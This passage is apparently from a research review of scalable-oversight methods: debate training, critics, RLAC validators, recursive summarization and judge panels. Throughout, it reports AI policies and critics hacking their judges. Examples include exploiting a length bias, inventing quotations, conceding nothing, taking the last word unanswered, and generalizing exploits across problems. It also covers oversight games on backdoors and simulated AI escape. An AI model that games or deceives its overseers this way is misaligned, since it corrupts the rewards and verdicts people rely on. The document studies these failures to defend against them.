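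Slower training in the debate run complicates this comparison. To keep training stable with two players, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate for debate to a quarter of its usual value, and only half of each batch trained the solver. After the same number of steps, the debate policy had therefore been under less pressure to exploit the judge. This could explain some of the delay in hacking, but it would not easily explain the higher peak. Comparing the runs at equal reward or equal KL divergence would help separate the effect of debate from that of slower training, but they plot their results only against training steps.

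They checked whether the solver and critic had stopped improving by matching each against opponents from slightly earlier and slightly later in training. The solver improved until about 40 percent of the way through training, and the critic until about 25 percent. They saw no clear sign of the cycle of forgetting and relearning that Irving and colleagues had worried about. This is encouraging for arguments that depend on training reaching an equilibrium. However, the test used only opponents from nearby points in training, so it can't rule out a very different strategy that would beat both players.

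With only a fifth of the training problems, the judge-only reward on those problems rose faster and accuracy on new problems was worse. The gap between training and validation reward was much smaller with an AI judge than with the verifiable reward. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a flaw in the judge may be exploitable on almost any problem, whereas a mathematical technique helps with only some. If so, a policy could learn an exploit from a few problems and use it everywhere, which would make it hard to prevent hacking by removing the problems where it first appears.

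### Simpler fixes and a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues also tried to protect the judge without adding an opponent. In one experiment, they showed the judge two solutions to the same problem and had it pick the better one, expecting a correct solution to make an incorrect one less convincing. The policy hacked this judge faster than it hacked the ordinary judge, because the judge often preferred a solution for reasons other than correctness. In another experiment, the policy had to write its solution as short numbered steps that the judge could check. Accuracy peaked lower and then declined faster than in the baseline. The researchers suspect that the format took effort away from the mathematics.

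In preliminary experiments, debates with a frozen critic and debates that allowed draws did no better than the judge alone. The benefit of debate seems to come from training the critic along with the solver, so that the critic can respond to new tricks as they appear.

Debate helped more when the judge was weaker. The researchers turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, which probably left it unable to solve the problems itself. A policy trained alone hacked this judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed the decline in the quality of the judge's verdicts, and letting the solver reply to the critic slowed it further. With replies allowed, accuracy came close to what ordinary debate had achieved with the standard judge. Replies made no difference with the standard judge, whose verdicts already stayed reliable without them.

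The weakened judge with the extra turn started with a lower coefficient than the standard judge in ordinary debate, but its coefficient fell at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues infer that how fast a judge deteriorates may matter more than how good it is at the start. That fits the evidence from single-judge training, where a judge's accuracy on a fixed test was a poor predictor of how the policy would turn out.

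With the weakened judge, the final answers improved even though neither player argued the way the researchers had hoped. The critic mostly bluffed, for example by inventing quotations from the solution, and the solver responded with accusations of its own.

### The critic's own judge hacking

In early debate runs, Kenton and colleagues did not limit how much the critic could write. Its objections grew much longer, and the critic began winning on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's bias toward long arguments. The solver's accuracy then collapsed. The researchers fixed this with a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, which they stated in the critic's instructions and enforced with a penalty proportional to the excess. Accuracy was similar under all three limits.

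Self-play trains the policy to find flaws both in solutions and in the judge. Until the researchers weakened one player, the policy's skill at finding flaws in the judge dominated, and debate did not work. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players somehow.

A word limit is a much narrower defense than a KL penalty because it blocks only one bias, which someone has to discover first. In this case, developers could have suspected a problem without knowing the correct answers, because the critic won nearly every debate. On very hard problems, though, most solutions are wrong, so an honest critic would also win most of the time.

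The limit did not make the critic honest. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. It ended up behaving the same way whether it was instructed to confirm correct solutions or to present the strongest case against every solution, because the reward outweighed the instructions. The critic learned to point out steps the solver had skipped or failed to justify, but also to quibble over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. When allowed 150 words, it became more emphatic and occasionally dominated the debate, although the solver's accuracy remained stable.

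Short objections can still be effective. In one debate, the solver minimized an expression by plugging in the lowest value one quantity could apparently take. The critic explained in fewer than a hundred words that the quantity could never reach that value, and the judge worked through the algebra and agreed. In another, the critic claimed that a correct solution to a logarithm problem contradicted itself, and the judge checked the claim and rejected it. But some errors take longer to explain than those in competition problems, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limit may keep the critic from explaining them. A flaw in a long proof or in a large change to a program could easily be such an error.

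The judge may also limit what debate can achieve. In a separate experiment, the researchers froze the solver and used the correct answers to train the critic. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong fairly well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The policy could therefore recognize many errors that it had trouble getting the judge to accept. The researchers suggest that the judge's votes may be too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may be slow to change its verdict. Either might help explain why debate leveled off below the verifiable reward.

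It is unclear whether the debate runs also used a KL penalty, the most common defense in ordinary RLHF. Kenton and colleagues do not mention a KL penalty or any other regularizer in the paper or its appendices, and they describe their reinforcement learning algorithm only as proprietary. If every run had a penalty, it failed to protect the judge-only policy, and debate's success may have depended on it. If no run had one, the baseline was less protected than an ordinary RLHF policy, and a well-tuned penalty might have closed some of the gap. The experiment therefore shows that debate helped in this training setup, but not that it can replace a KL penalty.

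### Better answers from a less reliable judge

A concurrent project, which Kenton and colleagues compare with their own, also trained debaters on competition mathematics with a weaker judge. The policy was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the judge was Llama 3.1 8B, and the published curves come from a single random seed. In the longer version of the debate, the solver proposed a solution, the critic objected, the solver replied, and the critic had the last word. The solver's proposals became more accurate throughout training, and their final accuracy was higher than with consultancy but lower than with training on the correct answers.

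The judge got much worse after about 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct proposals. The critic had learned to harshly condemn every proposal. Sometimes it agreed with a proposal at first and attacked it only in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. A stronger judge showed the same trend, but more gradually.

Both results can hold because the algorithm, like GRPO, compared each proposal's reward with the average for the same problem. A judge that becomes harsher toward every proposal therefore does not by itself change what the solver learns. Suppose 80 percent of proposals are correct, and the judge at first accepts 90 percent of the correct ones and 50 percent of the incorrect ones. Later, under the critic's influence, it accepts only 30 percent of the correct ones and 10 percent of the incorrect ones. The share of correct verdicts falls from 82 to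 42 percent, and the Matthews coefficient falls from about 0.42 to 0.18. But a correct proposal is still three times as likely to be accepted as an incorrect one, so the solver benefits from giving correct answers.

The learning signal does get weaker. In this example, the advantage of a correct proposal shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2 points of reward. If the critic keeps improving until the judge rejects everything, the advantage disappears and the solver can no longer learn. This may have happened in Kenton and colleagues' runs without a word limit, where the critic won almost every debate and accuracy collapsed. The concurrent project also limited its critic, but its limit of 768 tokens per turn was several times as long as Kenton and colleagues' limits. Its runs lasted only about a hundred steps, so longer ones might have collapsed in the same way.

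Kenton and colleagues found similar evidence that the solver can learn to answer correctly despite a dishonest critic. They told the critic to lead the weakened judge to the wrong verdict by attacking correct solutions and defending incorrect ones. Training did not correct this behavior, and the judge's verdicts became worse. They also told the solver to give wrong answers, but it stopped following that instruction and reached roughly the same peak accuracy as in an ordinary debate, apparently because solving the problem was still the easiest way to win. They call this a mild test, since a model that had learned to deceive through training might be harder to correct than one that was merely told to.

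The two teams interpret this kind of critic differently, partly because they want different things from debate. Kenton and colleagues care only about the solver's first answer, so they accept that the critic may be deceptive and compare it to a highly motivated defense attorney. Their judge also stayed reliable under the word limit, so they could treat the critic's deception as an acceptable drawback of training. The other team's judge deteriorated, which the team suggested might be its most important finding. The team attributed this to the rules of the game, which don't penalize the critic for false objections and always give it the last turn. It expected other models to behave the same way.

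The concurrent project's gains may also be easier to achieve than they appear. Kenton and colleagues point out that the project's policy could already solve most of the problems before training, and they think this led the other team to restrict the policy's reasoning artificially. Some of the improvement could have come from the policy learning to work within that restriction. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, so their policy still had a good deal of mathematics to learn.

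On tasks without correct answers, it would be difficult to tell a harmlessly harsh judge from one that no longer distinguishes good answers from bad. Total reward wouldn't separate the two, since both could accept few answers. Developers would have to check the judge on a sample of problems whose answers they know, and hope that it behaves the same way on the rest.

### Objections that an outside check can settle

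A false objection can succeed in debate because the same judge reads the objection and decides whether it is sound. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates these jobs. Its critic names one specific fault in an answer, and an external program, the validator, checks whether the fault is real. If it is, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed.

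The researchers applied this to short biographies and computer programs. For a biography, the critic picks a claim it predicts is false, and the validator looks it up in Wikipedia. For a program, the critic proposes an input on which the program might fail. The validator runs both the policy's program and a reference program on that input and compares the results.

The method relies on the fact that an answer that must meet every criterion fails if it misses even one. If each criterion is worth 1 when met and 0 when not, the whole answer is worth the minimum of these values. A critic that always found a failing criterion, if there was one, would therefore produce the right reward with one check.

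In the main biography experiment, an 8-billion-parameter policy wrote eight-sentence biographies, which contain about 30 facts each. Before training, 65.3 percent of its facts were correct. Training with the critic raised this to 88.9 percent. Checking every fact in every biography raised it to 86.7 percent and took almost six times as many checks. Training with ArmoRM, a fixed reward model that scores a whole answer without looking anything up, raised it only to 72.3 percent. On four-sentence biographies, ArmoRM made the same policy slightly less accurate than before training.

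The gains were smaller on programming. Training with the critic raised one policy's average score across several benchmarks from 50.8 to 53.2. Training on a fixed set of tests raised it to 52.3, and training with a fixed reward model lowered it to 49.1. The policy trained with the critic used only 2,000 problems, about 9 percent of the number available to the others.

Wu and colleagues replaced parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones mattered. The table shows the average number of facts per biography for a 4-billion-parameter policy.

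| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.62 | 12.08 | 61.9% |
| Critic with random verdicts from the validator | 19.84 | 12.83 | 60.7% |
| Frozen critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 82.5% |
| Critic trained with the policy | 21.58 | 4.84 | 81.7% |

Random verdicts eliminated the benefit, so the method depends on a validator that is usually right. Training with the frozen critic produced the highest share of correct facts, partly because the policy asserted less, and its biographies contained fewer correct facts than before training. Eisenstein and colleagues also saw policies assert less when trained to write factually accurate news summaries. With the trained critic, the policy made fewer errors and included more correct facts.

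The frozen critic became easier to evade as training went on. In the programming experiment, the share of its proposed tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3 to 33.9 percent, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39 percent. Training also made the critic better at identifying real errors. The untrained critic reviewed a biography of an Islamic scholar and wrongly disputed that she was a prominent scholar based in the United States. The trained critic correctly objected that a prayer she led took place in a church hall, not a mosque.

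These results agree with Kenton and colleagues' preliminary finding that a frozen critic doesn't help. But Kenton and colleagues also cite a best-of-n simulation of debate in which optimizing the critic added little.

The RLAC critic's reward also needed a defense, because the critic could have earned it by inventing a false statement and attributing it to the biography. The validator therefore first checks that the disputed claim appears in the sentence the critic points to. This check serves the same purpose as Kenton and colleagues' word limit, but it targets dishonest objections directly and doesn't restrict how much an honest critic can say.

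Wu and colleagues also retained something close to a KL penalty. They trained the policy with DPO, whose loss discourages the policy from moving too far from a reference model. However, they replaced the reference with the current policy after every round. This limits how far the policy moves in any one round, but the total distance from the original model can keep growing. As that distance grew, the policy trained with the critic kept becoming more accurate, while the policy trained with ArmoRM benefited little. In the programming runs, the policy still improved with an imperfect validator, whose reference programs came from another language model.

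RLAC is limited to tasks for which someone can build a validator. Checking Wikipedia can establish where a person was born, and running a program can show that it fails, but neither method can establish whether an essay is insightful or a research plan is wise. RLAC lies somewhere between debate and a verifiable reward. It makes checking practical when an answer has too many parts to check them all, but each part still has to be checkable.

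### Book summaries built from smaller summaries

Training by task decomposition has a longer history. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize entire novels. Raters would normally have to read a whole book before judging its summary. They describe their method as a form of amplification that splits the task by a fixed rule instead of letting the overseer choose how to split it.

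The rule cuts a book into short passages. The model summarizes each passage, then summarizes groups of those summaries until only one remains. At each level, human raters compare two versions of a summary. Above the lowest level, they judge the versions against the model-written summaries that went into them and never see the original text. The model's earlier work therefore helps people supervise its later work. The researchers estimate that collecting the same data without decomposition would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

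The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, wrote noticeably better summaries after reinforcement learning than after only imitating human summaries. People who had read the books gave more than 5 percent of the summaries from its best version a score of 6 out of 7, and more than 15 percent a score of 5. On average, though, its summaries were still far worse than those written by people, and many read like lists of events.

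Wu and colleagues kept most of the defenses that RLHF already used:

- They included a KL penalty in the reward.
- They repeatedly collected new comparisons on outputs from the current best policy and retrained the reward model on them.
- They capped the length of each summary and asked raters how good it was for its length, because a preference for longer summaries would otherwise have pushed the model to the cap.

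AI assistance here changed what the raters saw, but the policy still trained against a learned reward model that could make mistakes. The researchers therefore had no reason to drop the defenses against those mistakes, and they did not test what would happen without them. They said they hoped that optimizing for what people really care about would eventually make convenient but flawed proxies obsolete.

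Decomposition introduced errors that these defenses could not address. For example, the model summarized a passage from *Pride and Prejudice* in which someone asks for a character's hand. It saw only that passage, so it described a marriage proposal, although the wider chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance. A rater at the next level sees the summary but not the passage, so they would have no reason to object and could even penalize a version that left out the proposal. Whole-book summaries scored significantly lower than summaries at any single level because mistakes from every level accumulated.

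More training on the higher levels did not solve this. Models trained only on the first section of each book, covering the two lowest levels, did about as well as models trained on the full tree of summaries. The final 175-billion-parameter model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues did not thoroughly investigate the causes, so this decline can't be counted as overoptimization. They describe one difficulty with training on the full tree, which is that each new model writes lower-level summaries that differ from the ones used in its training, so its inputs at the higher levels are unfamiliar.

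The reward scheme also gave the method some protection. Each summary earned reward only for its quality at its own level, so a low-level summary could not earn more by making the overseer's later judgments more favorable. Rewarding the whole tree for the final summary might produce more coherent results, since training would then favor low-level summaries that include what later levels need. But it would also reward low-level summaries for misleading the raters at higher levels, as debate rewards a critic for misleading the judge.

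## Experiments with repeated sampling, simulated overseers and untrained debaters

Training two players against a judge takes a lot of compute, and a run may fail because of a badly chosen learning rate rather than because debate doesn't work. Several teams have therefore studied parts of the problem with less compute. Drawing many samples from a fixed model lets researchers separately adjust how strongly each player is optimized. Writing the overseer as a short program lets them choose which mistakes it makes. Having untrained models debate shows whether a critic's objections lead a judge to better verdicts. These designs miss much of what happens when large models train for a long time against a real judge, especially how a policy that finds a trick on one problem starts using it on others.

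### A game tree built from samples

Gould, Martin and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment used best-of-n to imitate debate training in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026). In the main experiments, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution, and, for longer debates, 20 replies to each critique. A weaker open model, Qwen3.6-35B, then judged whether the solution was correct, answering yes or no. The score was the probability it gave to "yes".

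The samples form a tree, with critiques branching from solutions and replies from critiques. For each solution, the researchers first favored the critiques that lowered its score most. They then favored the solutions that scored best after that criticism. They could set the optimization pressure on each player separately without drawing new samples.

Suppose the tree has only two solutions, A, which is wrong, and B, which is right. The judge alone gives A a score of 0.9 and B a score of 0.8, so selection picks A. Now suppose each solution has two possible critiques, after which A scores 0.8 or 0.1 and B scores 0.7 or 0.6. With an ordinary critic, each solution gets its average score, 0.45 for A and 0.65 for B, so selection picks B. With an optimized critic, each gets its lowest score, 0.1 for A and 0.6 for B, so selection still picks B and optimizing the critic doesn't change the choice.

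The main experiment used 28 questions from LiveCodeBench (programming problems), ARC-AGI-1 (puzzles about patterns in colored grids) and miniF2F (mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them). Sonnet 4.6 answered each question correctly on between 5 and 60 percent of attempts. On the programming problems, stronger selection using the judge alone raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. On the grid puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Adding a critic reversed the decline on the programming problems and reduced judge hacking on the Lean proofs.

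Letting the solver reply to the critic raised accuracy further on programming and grid puzzles but lowered it on Lean proofs, where the judge's approval rose sharply. The solver had instructions to defend its proof and never concede. The judge could not run the proof checker, so it probably had trouble telling a sound defense from a confident false one. To test whether debate helped only because it used more text, Arcadia Alignment also gave the solver a larger thinking budget and no critic. Debate still did better on programming and grid puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on Lean.

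Optimizing the critic made no significant difference to accuracy in any of the three domains. The result was similar with other debaters and judges, and with 30 questions chosen more randomly. The researchers consider the question open because stronger selection relies on fewer of the samples, which adds noise that could hide a small benefit.

The average also hides differences between questions. On five of the ten programming questions, a stronger critic helped because it was better at finding an input on which a wrong program failed. In one case, the program computed the average length of a random walk using a formula that the solver had guessed from a single example. A weak critique tested the formula on a small case, where it gave 6, and wrongly concluded that 6 was correct. The judge gave the program a 59 percent chance of being right. A stronger critique gave the correct value as 4,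 and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The correct value is 5, so the stronger critique was right to reject the program, but its arithmetic was also wrong, and a judge limited to one word had no room to check it. Selecting critiques by their effect on the judge favors specific, confident objections. These will often be true when the program is wrong, but false ones can be selected too.

### Frozen and trained critics

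Kenton and colleagues found that a frozen critic did not help in training, but in Arcadia Alignment's experiments, an unoptimized critic provided nearly all the benefit.

One possible explanation is that the sampling experiments applied too little pressure. Choosing the best of 10 samples gives a KL divergence of only about 1.4 nats, and the best of 20 about 2. Arcadia Alignment argues that this is enough, because the judge's approval rose by more than 20 points and accuracy sometimes fell. But those results show only that the pressure was enough to exploit a judge with no critic. With a critic, accuracy was mostly still rising when the experiments ended, although in some cases it had begun to fall. A stronger critic may help only once the solver has learned to get past an ordinary one.

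The critic may also have needed stronger optimization. In a variant of the earlier example, each solution has 50 critiques. Only one of A's exposes the flaw, lowering its score to 0.1, while the other 49 leave it at 0.8. Half of B's critiques still leave its score at 0.7 and half at 0.6. A's average is about 0.79, so an ordinary critic leaves the wrong solution ahead. A critic that uses the most damaging of 10 draws finds the important critique only 18 percent of the time, which gives A an expected score of 0.67, still above B's 0.60. With 20 draws, A's expected score falls to 0.57 and selection picks B. Optimizing a critic can therefore appear useless until the critic is strong enough to change the ranking.

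The experiments also differed in how many critiques went into each score. A follow-up analysis posted with the Arcadia Alignment results found that averaging many ordinary critiques had a large effect, while choosing the most damaging ones made little difference except on programming problems with replies. The "unoptimized critic" was therefore closer to a panel of up to 50 critics than to a single one. In Kenton and colleagues' main runs, the judge saw one critique of each solution and voted on it eight times. If their frozen critic worked the same way, its reward would have been much noisier.

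The critics' instructions may have mattered too. Arcadia Alignment forbade its critic to concede that a solution was correct. Kenton and colleagues' critic often conceded until training made it adversarial. A suitable prompt may therefore provide part of what that critic learned from training.

The type of judge seems less important. Arcadia Alignment's usual judge answered immediately, whereas Kenton and colleagues' judge reasoned first. When the Arcadia researchers repeated the programming experiment with a judge that reasoned and voted eight times, accuracy without a critic improved, but optimizing the critic still added little.

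The most convincing explanation is that sampling involves no learning across questions. If a model uses a trick in one solution out of a thousand, the trick has about a 5 percent chance of appearing in a pool of 50, and finding it on one question doesn't make it more common on the next. In training, a policy that succeeds with a trick on one problem can carry it over to others, as Kenton and colleagues suspect. A frozen critic cannot learn to flag a trick that has become common. In the RLAC programming runs, the frozen critic exposed fewer errors as training continued.

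If this explanation is right, a prompted critic may be enough for choosing among a few dozen samples, while a long training run needs a critic that keeps learning. The evidence is limited, because Kenton and colleagues describe their frozen-critic runs only briefly, as preliminary experiments. Training against a frozen critic that never concedes, with several critiques of each solution, would help distinguish between the explanations. Sampling can help show whether a judge is easy to exploit, but a good result with a few dozen samples is weak evidence that a debate will stay reliable in training.

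### Overseers with known flaws

*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* describes an experiment in which researchers programmed an overseer's flaws and trained a policy to exploit them. The task was a simplified version of the party game CodeNames. The policy, built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, saw six good words and four bad ones and gave a one-word clue. A fixed guesser then chose words in order of their similarity to the clue and stopped when it reached a bad one. The true score was the number of good words the guesser chose.

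The overseer was a short program that tried to predict this score by comparing words with the clue. The researchers gave it one of three flaws:

- A lazy overseer ignored two of the six good words, so it sometimes scored clues too low.
- A negligent overseer ignored two of the four bad words, so it sometimes scored clues too high.
- A biased overseer considered every word but halved the similarity of two bad words, which also made it score clues too high.

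The overseer could have two kinds of help. In consultancy, the policy listed the good words it was aiming for, so the overseer did not have to search for them. With critiques, a second model trained alongside the policy also made three claims. Each claim was that a particular bad word was closer to the clue than one of the listed words, and the overseer only had to check these claims.

Ordinary training may not find every weakness in an overseer, so the researchers repeated the runs with an added incentive to cheat. It rewarded the policy for scoring well with the flawed overseer but badly with a flawless one. The incentive had no effect where the two overseers agreed. The table gives the policy's true score without the incentive and then with it, at a weight of 0.75.

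| Overseer | No assistance | Consultancy | Critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless | 3.29 → 3.29 | 3.11 → 3.11 | 2.95 → 2.87 |
| Lazy | 3.06 → 2.71 | 3.11 → 3.11 | 2.95 → 2.87 |
| Negligent | 2.78 → 1.73 | 2.70 → 2.35 | 2.95 → 2.87 |
| Biased | 2.69 → 1.46 | 2.76 → 2.38 | 2.60 → 2.40 |

With a negligent overseer and no assistance, the incentive cut the true score from 2.78 to 1.73, while the overseer's estimate stayed at about 4. With critiques, the true score fell only from 2.95 to 2.87. Critiques improved the score by just 0.17 without the incentive, so an experiment that left it out would have made oversight with and without critiques look nearly equivalent. Testing an overseer only against a policy that isn't trying to cheat may miss most of the overseer's weakness.

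The rows for flawless, lazy and negligent overseers are identical under critiques because the researchers designed the game that way. Once a critic points to the relevant bad word, it doesn't matter that the overseer would have skipped it. The experiment therefore shows how much protection critics give if they correct negligence, not whether real critics do so. With a flawless overseer, the policy scored lower with critiques (2.95) than without assistance (3.29), even though the critique runs had twice as many training steps. The researchers note that training had not fully converged.

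Critiques did not correct bias, because the biased overseer misjudged the comparison that the critic prompted it to make. Without the incentive, the policy did slightly worse with critiques than with no assistance (2.60 compared with 2.69). With the incentive, the biased overseer agreed with the flawless one only 65 percent of the time, even with critiques. The incentive reduced the true score less with critiques than without assistance, so critiques may make an uncorrected flaw harder to exploit. But the assisted runs also used a different reward scale, so the same weight may not have applied the same pressure.

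The researchers distinguish errors of attention from errors of weighting, a distinction that applies well beyond the game. Assistance can correct errors of attention, in which an overseer overlooks something that matters. For example, if a judge skips over a wrong step in a proof, a critic can point to it. Assistance cannot reliably correct errors of weighting, in which the overseer sees the right evidence but judges it badly. If a judge favors long arguments, a critic can exploit that bias, as the critic in Kenton and colleagues' early debates did. Correcting errors of weighting, or keeping a policy away from them, requires something other than a critic who reports to the same judge.

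The CodeNames critic had no opportunity to exploit its overseer like this. As a commenter on the study pointed out, the most damaging critique it could make named the bad word most similar to the clue, which is the same word that determines the true score. A critique could therefore never be both persuasive and false, so the experiment leaves out one of the main dangers of training a critic. In this respect it resembles RLAC, where an outside program checks each objection, much more than debate in ordinary language.

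The researchers also replaced the trained policy with best-of-n selection, drawing clues at random and keeping one with the highest reward. When they chose among eight clues with the negligent overseer and no assistance, the incentive reduced the true score from 2.16 to 1.12. The incentive affected selection more than training, whereas the usual worry is that sampling underestimates reward hacking. The selection program computed both overseers' scores for every clue, so it could pick the clues on which they disagreed most, while the policy had to learn a general strategy. The researchers suspect that selection also benefited from random quirks in how the guesser measured similarity.

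### Critics as a source of better reward labels

In training, a judge that approves a wrong answer is more dangerous than one that rejects a right answer, because the approval teaches the policy to repeat the mistake, while the rejection only withholds a reward. Several experiments have tested whether a critic reduces wrong approvals when the debaters are untrained. One of the earlier experiments, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), compared debate with consultancy across a range of tasks. Its researchers, several of whom later worked on the debate training runs, cautioned that it gave no direct evidence about debate as a training method.

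Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps. A strong model answered a question, and another copy of it acted as the critic, choosing whether to agree with the answer. After some rebuttals, a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The researchers measured the judge's performance by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying right and wrong answers, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything.

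Debate improved on consultancy by 14 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no significant difference in the other two. One of the three gains shrank to about 7 points with a simpler prompt. In the pairings where debate helped, the judge's rate of approving wrong answers fell by 7.3 to 10 points, while its rate of rejecting right answers barely changed. The critic might give the judge an input that breaks a program or point out where an answer contradicts the example grids.

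Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference between the pairings to two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims rather than just summarize them. In the successful pairings, judges did their own checking in at least 91 percent of the correct debate verdicts that the researchers reviewed. In one unsuccessful pairing, the judge, gpt-oss-20B, checked answers in 67 to 82 percent of the reviewed correct verdicts when it had no critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent when it had one. Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairings, so five pairings are too few to show that each condition is necessary.

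The strong model was better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairings, including the two in which debate failed, so that ability alone isn't enough. Success depended on the critic's advantage over the judge. In the programming pairings where the researchers tried adding a second consultant instead of a critic, it did not produce the same benefit, so the improvement there was not simply due to more computation. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and rebuttals added nothing.

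*When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a later update by the same researchers, added mathematics problems, bringing the total to eight combinations of models and tasks. Debate did better than consultancy in five of them. However, a judge that reads only the answer is closer to ordinary AI feedback than one that also hears a consultant defend it. The table includes this answer-only baseline. Scores are macro-F1.

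| Task | Debater and judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Grid puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
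| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

The gpt-oss gain in mathematics disappears when debate is compared with showing the judge the answer alone. Consultancy did worse than this baseline in all three mathematics rows, so part of debate's apparent benefit there came from avoiding the harm done by a one-sided defense. The larger gains in programming and on grid puzzles remain.

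The update also reports that the judge in the stronger Qwen pairing had a recall, or share of cases correctly identified, of 0.875 when the critic was right but only 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The other pairings the researchers examined showed the same pattern. Some of the drop is explained by question difficulty, since the questions a strong critic gets wrong are probably harder. Even so, Elasky and colleagues conclude that much of the time the judges likely accepted the critic's opinion without checking it, despite instructions to check.

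A judge that mostly repeats the critic's opinion is useful as long as the critic is better informed. But if developers trained a policy on such verdicts, the policy would in effect be optimizing against the critic. In these pairings, the critic is a copy of the model that wrote the answer and is usually from the same model family as the judge, so all of them may miss the same mistakes. Most of the critics' errors were approvals of wrong answers, which is the kind of error a policy can exploit.

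One commenter objected that macro-F1 might favor debate because it rewards judges that say yes and no about equally often. The researchers recalculated the results with a measure that gives random guessing a score of zero, and all five improvements remained significant. Plain accuracy also rose, by 7.6 to 10.9 points in the three original successes. The commenter also pointed out that the critic was free to agree and had no incentive to win, so the arrangement resembled an AI judge with an extra checking step more than an adversarial debate. The researchers acknowledge this and say they don't know how either kind of debate would hold up under optimization.

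### Wider gaps between the overseer and the model

The future systems that developers most want to oversee may be much more capable than any trusted judge. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how oversight changes as this gap grows. They had language models of varying ability play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to maintain it. They measured general ability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's preferences. A 400-point gap in these ratings means people are expected to prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven.

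From the results, they estimated how often a chain of oversight would succeed, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next, and every step has to work. With a gap of 400 points between the first and last models and the best number of steps, the estimated chance that oversight would succeed was 51.7 percent for debate, 13.5 percent for the social deduction game Mafia, 10 percent for detecting hidden backdoors in code, and 9.4 percent for a simulated attempt by an AI to escape. The rates fell as the gap widened.

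Debate's 51.7 percent success rate is barely better than guessing. A judge that picks one of two debaters at random is right half the time, whereas a random player almost never wins the other games. Engels and colleagues point out that debate's success rate approaches 50 percent as the gap grows.

On questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at winning. This would be encouraging for oversight if it held in training, but these debaters were only instructed to argue a side. Training would reward them for whatever persuades the judge, which could make them better at winning. The estimates also assume that the debaters won't cooperate to deceive the judge.

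These debates were free-form, meaning the rules did not require debaters to break their arguments into claims a judge could check separately. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines that format. The prover-estimator protocol was designed to impose more structure, but none of the experiments in this section tested it.

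The effect of debate also depends on the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded what judges believed before each debate, to separate the debate's effect from what they already knew. Judges who began with less confidence benefited more. People used debates to correct their mistakes, but weaker AI models did not, so experiments with AI judges may underestimate how much debate can help people. But the reward in training will usually come from AI judges, and a critic can protect that reward only if its objections change the judges' verdicts.

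## Tests of judge panels, rubric changes and judge retraining

A critic changes what the judge reads, but not the judge or its instructions. Developers can also change these by adding judges, altering the rubric, or retraining the judge as the policy changes.

### How shared errors weaken a panel

A panel of AI judges is the counterpart of a reward-model ensemble, with the judges' average or majority verdict as the reward. Like an ensemble, it removes only the errors that its members make independently. Suppose each of three judges wrongly passes 10 percent of bad answers. If they err independently, two or more of them pass the same bad answer only 2.8 percent of the time. If they always err together, the majority passes 10 percent of bad answers, the same as a single judge, but uses three times the compute.

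Even an independent panel offers less protection when a policy can make many attempts. If a policy makes 100 attempts at a problem and all of them are bad, the chance that a majority of the judges accepts at least one is about 94 percent. Requiring all three judges to agree lowers this to about 10 percent. However, if each judge also rejects 10 percent of good answers, a unanimous panel rejects 27 percent of them. Requiring unanimity adds no protection when the judges all make the same errors.

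Real panels fall somewhere in between. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express this as an effective number of judges,

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ),

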